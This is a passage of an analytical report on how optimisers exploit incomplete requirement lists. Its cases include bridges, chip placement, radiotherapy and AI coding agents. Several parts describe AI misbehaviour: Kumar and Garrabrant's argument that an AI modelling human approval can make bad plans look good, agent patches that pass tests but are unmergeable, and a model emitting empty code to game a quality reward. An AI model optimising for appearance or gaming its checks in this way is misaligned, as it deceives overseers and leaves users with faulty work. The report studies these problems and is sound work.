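A person can reject a design only for faults she notices. Suppose the software shows an engineer only the mass and deflection of brackets B, D and E. D is the heaviest and bends the most, so she would discard it first, even though it is the only one the users can accept. If the software also showed drawings, a maintenance technician might notice that the welds on B are hard to reach. He might not notice that the foundry can't cast E, so the choice of reviewer also matters.

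Physicians face the same difficulty with tissue that is not named on the screen. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* describes clinicians concentrating on the targets and the most critical organs during navigation, while "unspecified tissues tend to be less important". It also reports considerable variation with the physician's experience. In *Bi-level Multi-criteria Optimization for Risk-informed Radiotherapy*, Schubert, Teichert and colleagues (2026) point out that navigation normally uses the same dose criteria for everyone and ignores biological risk factors that make some patients more vulnerable. They propose adding these risks to the quantities a physician can navigate, which again requires someone to list and model them first.

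The display can also mislead about what is possible. Howard and colleagues calculated the set of plans ten times for one patient, with identical settings. The limit for the upper and middle swallowing muscles appeared achievable in seven runs and unachievable in the other three, probably because of randomness in the optimiser. A physician who saw one of those three runs might have given up on an achievable goal. For another patient, converting the mixture into a deliverable plan added 1.8 Gy to the spinal canal dose, which then exceeded its limit, so the planner had to start again.

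People also have limited patience. Lombardi and colleagues mention a study that produced more than 50,000 energy plans. Viewing them all at ten seconds each would take about 139 hours, so people have to filter them first. A filter on cost and total wind capacity will hide some plans that would have met an unlisted requirement, just as a Pareto search does. People probably also choose less carefully as they tire. In radiotherapy, Müller and colleagues' average navigation time for prostate plans fell from 13 minutes in the first half of the cases to 7 in the second, but this could reflect practice, fatigue or both.

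Even experts who see the same information may disagree. Howard and colleagues cite a study by Cagni and colleagues in which judges scored head and neck plans. The scores varied between judges, and also when the same judge scored a plan again. Oncologists agreed with one another no better than they did with medical physicists. When a person chooses among the candidates, the result therefore depends partly on who chooses and when.

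### Revising until the result looks right

After rejecting a design, a reviewer can rewrite the formulation, run the optimiser again and inspect the new result. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that repeating this until a design passes biases the process towards bad designs whose faults the reviewer can't see, because she passes those as well as good ones.

Suppose, for example, that one formulation in five yields a good bracket, and a reviewer passes every good bracket and one in ten of the bad ones. In a single round, she has a 20% chance of accepting a good bracket and an 8% chance of accepting a bad one. If she repeats the process until a bracket passes, these chances rise to 71% and 29%, and the ratio between them stays the same.

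The ratio gets worse if the revisions remove only the faults she can see, because the bad brackets that remain are harder to recognise. If she missed half of them instead of a tenth, and still only one formulation in five yielded a good bracket, two-thirds of the brackets she accepted would be bad. Revisions should also produce more good brackets, so the effect depends on whether they fix real faults faster than they hide others.

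Kumar and Garrabrant expect this bias to be much stronger when the designing system has a model of people. They imagine an advanced AI system that designs a city's transit network. Its owners test it on data from made-up cities, and it returns sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments and figures. If the system models transport but not people, a plan that looks good probably is good, because the search wasn't optimizing for appearance. If the system also predicts what people will approve of, it can improve a plan's appearance directly, so the owners' approval is weaker evidence that the plan is good. They compare this to an exam, where a student's score shows her knowledge if she has studied the subject, but mostly shows that she can pass exams if she has practised only on past papers.

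When the search includes a model of human approval, candidates can be selected for looking good more often, because this selection can act on every candidate the system considers rather than only when a person inspects a result and sends it back. A structural optimiser might take several hundred steps in each run, while the engineer revises the formulation five or six times.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue this but report no experiment. They expect people to be fooled to the extent that a good-looking bad design is easier to produce than a good one. They propose keeping the audit independent of whatever shaped the design. In radiotherapy, a trial like DARS comes close to this, because patients report how well they swallow, which no dose map can show. For the bracket, the engineer could have the foundry make a trial casting, which would rule out E however good its drawing looked.

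## Where the list of requirements can be completed in practice

If a trial casting fails, the engineer learns why and adds the reason to her list. If she keeps testing designs, they may eventually stop revealing missing requirements. The enumeration argument gives no reason to expect this, yet engineers in some fields work from their lists for years and seldom find a requirement missing.

An estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing gives a rough idea of how close a list of requirements is to complete. The number of kinds of fault that reviewers have seen in exactly one design, divided by the number of designs they have reviewed, is roughly the number of new kinds of fault to expect in the next design. If 50 brackets have revealed eight kinds of fault, three of which appeared in only one bracket each, the estimate is 3/50, or about one new kind of fault in every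 17 brackets.

The estimate assumes that the next design comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Adding a constraint breaks this assumption, because the optimiser then moves to designs it had previously passed over. Castability, for example, made no difference until the inspection limit ruled out bracket B. A long run of faultless designs is therefore good evidence only about similar designs.

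Four conditions seem to make it more likely that a list will close:

1. The requirements are stable and codified. People have written them down, and they change more slowly than engineers learn them.
2. The optimiser has few degrees of freedom, so new designs resemble old ones.
3. Violations show before use, in a calculation, a test or an inspection.
4. Mistakes are cheap enough to learn from, so engineers can afford many of them.

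These conditions are this report's own synthesis, not an established test. The first two limit how much there is to learn, and the other two affect how fast engineers can learn it. If twelve requirements are missing and each failed trial reveals one, a firm can find them all with twelve castings at $500 each, but nobody could do the same with twelve bridges.

### Structural design codes

A structural design code is a published list of checks that a building or bridge must pass. In simplified form, a typical strength check is

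φ·R ≥ γ₁·Q₁ + γ₂·Q₂ + …,

where R is the calculated strength of a member and the Qs are the loads on it, such as its own weight, people and wind. The factors γ are usually above 1 and φ is below 1. With every γ at 1.5 and φ at 0.9, a member that only just passes can carry 1.67 times the expected load. An optimiser that removes all the spare material still leaves this margin, because the code's writers have built it into the constraint. It allows for many small errors that nobody has itemised.

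Failures have lengthened these lists. In 1847 the Dee Bridge in Chester collapsed under a train soon after workers had added ballast to its deck, and a royal commission then investigated the use of iron in railway bridges. In 1968 a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a London tower block, brought down a corner of the building. British regulations then required that damage to a tall building should not be out of proportion to its cause. Engineers can check this by removing a single column or wall from the calculation and seeing whether the rest still stands. The check is the same whether the column is destroyed by an explosion, a lorry or something nobody has thought of, so one requirement covers many causes that the list does not name.

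Ordinary buildings meet the first condition well. They largely meet the second, because most of them combine standard beams, columns and slabs. Calculations and site inspections catch many violations before anyone moves in. Buildings fail the fourth condition, because a collapse is too harmful a way to learn. Building codes still work because they pass on what earlier generations learned from such failures. Being able to make mistakes without serious harm therefore matters most while engineers are still adding to the list of requirements, and less once others can copy it.

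Even a mature list of requirements can omit something. A building can pass its strength checks and still be uncomfortable, and in the 1970s people on the top floors of the John Hancock Tower in Boston reported motion sickness.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading suspension-bridge engineer who had also worked on the Golden Gate Bridge. An earlier proposal stiffened the deck with trusses 25 feet (7.6 m) deep. Moisseiff replaced them with solid steel girders 8 feet (2.4 m) deep, which made the bridge cheaper and more elegant.

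The designers had checked the bridge for its own weight, for traffic and for the steady sideways push of the wind. Federal investigators later agreed that it could safely resist all the static forces that engineers usually considered. What the checks left out was how the deck would move. A simple model of a twisting deck is

I·θ″ + (c − a(U))·θ′ + k·θ = 0,

where θ is the angle of twist and each prime marks a rate of change over time. I is the deck's resistance to being turned faster or slower, k is its stiffness, and c is the damping that drains energy from the motion. The term a(U) represents the energy that wind at speed U feeds back into the motion, because a twisting deck changes the flow of air around itself.

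A static check compares a steady load with the stiffness k and the strength of the steel, and leaves out both c and a(U). Once a(U) exceeds c, each swing is larger than the last, even if the deck could easily carry the steady load. If the net damping is −1% of the value that would just prevent a swing, the swings grow by about 6.5% per cycle and double in about 11 cycles. The Tacoma deck twisted roughly once every five seconds, so at that growth rate the twist would double in under a minute.

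On the day of the collapse, the wind blew at only about 42 miles per hour (68 km/h). The deck had moved up and down in the wind for months. That morning it began to twist instead, and it fell about an hour later.

Moisseiff had few main dimensions to choose, so the second condition seemed to hold. But he chose a deck depth far outside recent experience. The depth of the girders was 1/350 of the main span, compared with about 1/168 for the Golden Gate Bridge. Wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, then in Virginia, in 1854. Later bridges were mostly heavier or stiffer, so a check on oscillation would not have changed their design, and engineers stopped thinking about oscillation. A codified list can therefore lose a requirement while it is inactive, and this one began to bind again when decks became slender.

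The deck moved noticeably even during construction, and Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington was testing models and had suggested remedies shortly before the collapse. By then the bridge was already carrying traffic, so the violation had been discovered too late to fix inexpensively.

The replacement opened in October 1950 with the same 2,800-foot (853 m) main span. Its trusses are 33 feet (10 m) deep, openings in its deck let air through, and engineers tested models of it in a wind tunnel before building it. Such tests became normal practice for long suspension bridges. They added an item to the list of requirements and also changed the third and fourth conditions, because only a model is lost when a deck twists apart in a wind tunnel.

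### Chip placement

Chip designers can have a nearly complete list and still optimise something else. Placement is the step that decides where each block of circuitry goes on a chip. The finished chip must run at its intended speed, stay within limits on power and area, and satisfy the factory's rules. Software can check nearly all of this before manufacture, but only after further steps such as routing the wires, which take far too long to repeat for every candidate placement. A placement program therefore often minimises a proxy such as

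W + λ·C + γ·D.

W is the estimated wire length. The program draws the smallest rectangle around each group of points that must be connected, then adds up the widths and heights of all the rectangles. C is congestion, which compares the wires likely to cross each small region with the space available for them. D is density, the share of each region that the blocks fill, usually taken over the fullest regions. The weights λ and γ are fixed penalties that somebody has to choose.

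The proxy captures little about timing, because a chip can run only as fast as its slowest path allows. In an invented example, ten signals each need a wire no longer than 3 mm to arrive in time. Placement P has nine wires of 1 mm and one of 4 mm, a total of 13 mm. Placement Q has ten wires of 1.5 mm, a total of 15 mm. If congestion and density are equal, P gets the better proxy score, although one of its signals arrives late. The delay may also be worse than the wire's length suggests, because delay in a wire without amplifiers grows roughly with the square of length. A signal would then take about 16 times as long to cross the 4 mm wire as a 1 mm wire.

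*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) introduced a benchmark called ChiPBench to see how much such gaps matter. Its researchers, at the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei, ran six AI-based placement algorithms on a set of chip designs, took each placement through the remaining design steps, and measured the final performance, power and area. The proxies were often substantially misaligned with these results, so the team recommends that AI researchers concentrate on the final measures instead. The experiment tested programs from July 2024, so it does not show how well current ones perform.

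Engineers know that the signals must arrive on time and have software that checks this, but the search omits the check because it is slow. The enumeration argument therefore does not explain this failure. An engineer can find most violations well before use by running the full process on a few of the best placements and rejecting those that fail. A mistake found at this stage wastes computing time, whereas one found after manufacture can cost millions of dollars. As with any filter, the proxy may still discard every good placement before the full check begins.

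### Software that passes its tests

For AI systems that write software, the crisp objective is to pass a set of tests. An agent receives the project's code and a description of a fault or missing feature, then submits a patch to the code, which a program tests automatically. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reward design, lists correctness, efficiency, security and readability among the goals of software. It also notes that designers can build rewards from executable feedback, such as tests and records of how a program ran. Ordinary tests measure mainly correctness, so documentation, readability and ease of maintenance are left out of the objective unless somebody adds them.

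METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured part of this loss in its *Research Update* (August 2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed all the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none good enough to merge into the project without changes.

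Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other code quality problems. One still got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four patches mergeable. The faults outside the main function were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed, which suggests that passing the tests was a poor indicator of whether a patch had them. This is weak evidence because only four patches passed. The reviewers had not written the original code, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

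A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide which pull requests (PRs, or patches submitted for merging) enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automated tests. Five models wrote the patches: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

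The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the test score and the merge rate from about 35 percentage points to about 24. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

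Maintainers rejected some of the code for bad style or for ignoring the project's standards. They rejected other code because it broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem, so the tests had missed some of the faults they were meant to catch. The setting was also artificial, because the maintainers had no automated checks to help them and the agents could not respond to comments, as human contributors normally can. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults and does not claim that the models were incapable of better work.

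The 68% figure is relevant to the first condition. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, which suggests that some requirements depend on who is reviewing and when. The list cannot be fully completed while reviewers disagree about what belongs on it, though the age of the patches and the missing checks may explain some of these rejections.

Test scores have become less informative. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems in training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies followed by new experiments, reports that by 1 September 2026 the leading system passed 97% of the benchmark. At that level, passing the tests hardly distinguishes one system from another, even if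 their patches differ in other ways.

### When maintainers do merge the code

A maintainer's approval adds many unwritten requirements at once, but it is also a proxy. *Merged, Not Measured* (September 2026) examined patches that coding agents claimed would make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower on its main workload. Only about one performance patch in nine included a test of the speed it promised. Nearly half of the merged patches also changed the software's behaviour on inputs their tests did not cover.

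Other evidence from the same month is more favourable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged patches for 90 days and compared five coding agents with human contributors. Maintainers reversed patches from the agent Codex about half as often as human ones, and patches from Devin about 1.3 times as often. Reversal rates for the other three agents did not differ measurably from the human rate. None of the five caused measurably more follow-up work per changed line. Agents' merged code therefore does not seem to create unusual maintenance problems, at least within three months. But maintainers had already screened these patches, and some maintenance problems take years to appear. The third condition holds for a broken feature, but much less for a design that will be awkward to extend.

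### Adding quality to the reward

Developers could try to close the gap by rewarding quality as well as correctness, but rewarding quality alone does not work. Kadam cites a system called REAL, whose model learned to produce empty code or comments when researchers removed the tests from the reward. Empty code has no long functions or awkward names, so it scores very well on quality. In another study the review cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had satisfied CodeQL, a program that looks for faults.

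Kadam's own experiments, published in October 2026, tested a combined reward. He trained two versions of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on passing the tests and on getting no warnings from static analysers, which are programs that inspect code without running it. For a fair comparison, the untrained model also got four attempts at each task. The experimenter kept an attempt that passed the visible tests and had the fewest weighted warnings. The larger of the two models gave these results:

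| Measure | Untrained, one attempt | Untrained, best of four | Trained, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines (lower is better) | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 |
| Complexity score per function (lower is better) | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Readability rating from an AI judge, 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Programs both correct and secure against attack | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.2% |
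| Tasks solved on HumanEval+, an older test set | 96.1% | 94.0% | 88.3% |

Training produced a third fewer warnings than choosing the best of four attempts, but the reward included warnings. The differences in complexity, readability and security were too small to distinguish from chance. Human ratings, pooled over both models, rose by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, with an uncertainty of about 0.26. The fall in the HumanEval+ score may be specific to that test set. The smaller model's score rose, and neither model's performance changed measurably on programming contests held after its training.

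Adding these criteria to the reward therefore improved the listed quantity but little else that was measured. However, analyser warnings cover only some of what a maintainer cares about, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the reward covered all of it.

Rubrics, written lists of criteria for a particular task, could supply a broader reward. At least two projects from April 2026, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and *SWE-TRACE* (2026), use them to train software agents. In *SWE-TRACE*, a language model writes a rubric for each issue. Its criteria may cover which files and functions to change, what kind of change to make, whether the agent works in an orderly way, and whether it stays within a budget of steps. For example, a criterion may require the agent to update an interface or preserve a property that must always hold, but none of the listed kinds covers readable code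 or good documentation. A reward that uses a rubric can therefore still omit much of what the tests omit.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (January 2026) used rubrics to choose among finished patches. The rubrics agreed well with human-written tests and exposed faults that the tests might miss. Some rubrics required too much detail, were repetitive or conflicted with the tests. The paper suggested having people edit the rubrics and left their use as a training reward to later work.

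FrontierCode shows how much work a good rubric takes. Cognition, the company that makes Devin, released this benchmark in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote criteria for 150 tasks, covering correctness, tests, style, readability and whether a patch changes only what it needs to. The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, and a patch that fails any of these scores zero.

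One task asks an agent to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same message either way, so a test of the output passes. But if somebody later changes where the function sends its text, the message will split in two, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

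Lu and colleagues also describe a way to look for gaps in a list before relying on it:

1. The maintainer writes the rubric and records the reason for each item.
2. She then acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to earn a passing score with a deliberately bad patch. An AI agent also looks for ways to cheat.
3. She writes a good patch that differs from the expected one. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid.
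4. She writes four patches of different quality and checks that their scores spread out as intended.
5. Other reviewers examine the task and can send it back.

This procedure reveals violations early and limits the harm from mistakes. But each of the 150 tasks took a maintainer more than 40 hours, for a total of over 6,000 hours. Each task also has its own list, and a criterion about warning messages in one program may be useless in the next. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of wrongly accepted patches than on SWE-bench Pro, another test-based benchmark. Cognition measured this itself and has a commercial interest in the result.

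In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Newer models have since appeared, and by October Kadam found a quality penalty of only 1.3 to 7.6 points among leading models on FrontierCode. On SusVibes, a benchmark that also tests security, the same models' pass rates were 38 to 44 points higher on functional tests than on security tests. Comparing penalties across benchmarks is risky, but the gap seems much wider for security than for ordinary code quality.

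He also found that models which solved more programming problems wrote code with fewer maintainability and security warnings, without any special instruction. The correlation across 13 models was about −0.96 for maintainability, but the code was hardly any faster. This is some evidence against a strong version of the enumeration argument, because properties that a prompt omits can improve along with the ones it names. However, the developers may have rewarded clean code during training too, so the result doesn't show that training omitted those properties.

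### The cases compared

The first four cases in the table below come from this section, and the others are airfoil design, radiotherapy planning, energy planning and topology optimisation. The ratings are rough judgements, and they cannot confirm the four conditions because the conditions are partly based on these cases.

Having few degrees of freedom seems to be the least necessary condition. In chip placement and topology optimisation, the optimiser has enormous freedom, yet engineers know most of what they have to check. Lists are closest to complete where people have written the requirements down and can detect most violations before use. It is not enough for mistakes to do little harm if the other conditions are missing. In AI-written software, for example, a maintainer can easily reject a patch and still not have a list that works for the next project.

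| Case | Stable and codified? | Few degrees of freedom? | Violations show before use? | Mistakes cheap? | Has the list closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buildings | yes | mostly | mostly | no, but codes pass on old lessons | mostly |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | not for so slender a deck | yes | only after construction | no | no; engineers added wind oscillation afterwards |
| Chip placement | yes | no | mostly, once the full design process has run | yes, before manufacture | mostly, but the search uses a short proxy |
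| AI-written software | partly | no | partly; maintenance problems appear later | yes, if a reviewer catches them | no |
| Airfoils | for familiar aircraft | varies | partly, in simulation | yes, in simulation | for familiar aircraft |
| Radiotherapy | mostly | no | doses do, side effects do not | no | mostly, though trials still add items |
| Energy planning | no | no | seldom | no | no |
| Topology optimisation | for common manufacturing rules | no | often, in simulation or a trial print | yes, for a trial print | for common manufacturing faults |
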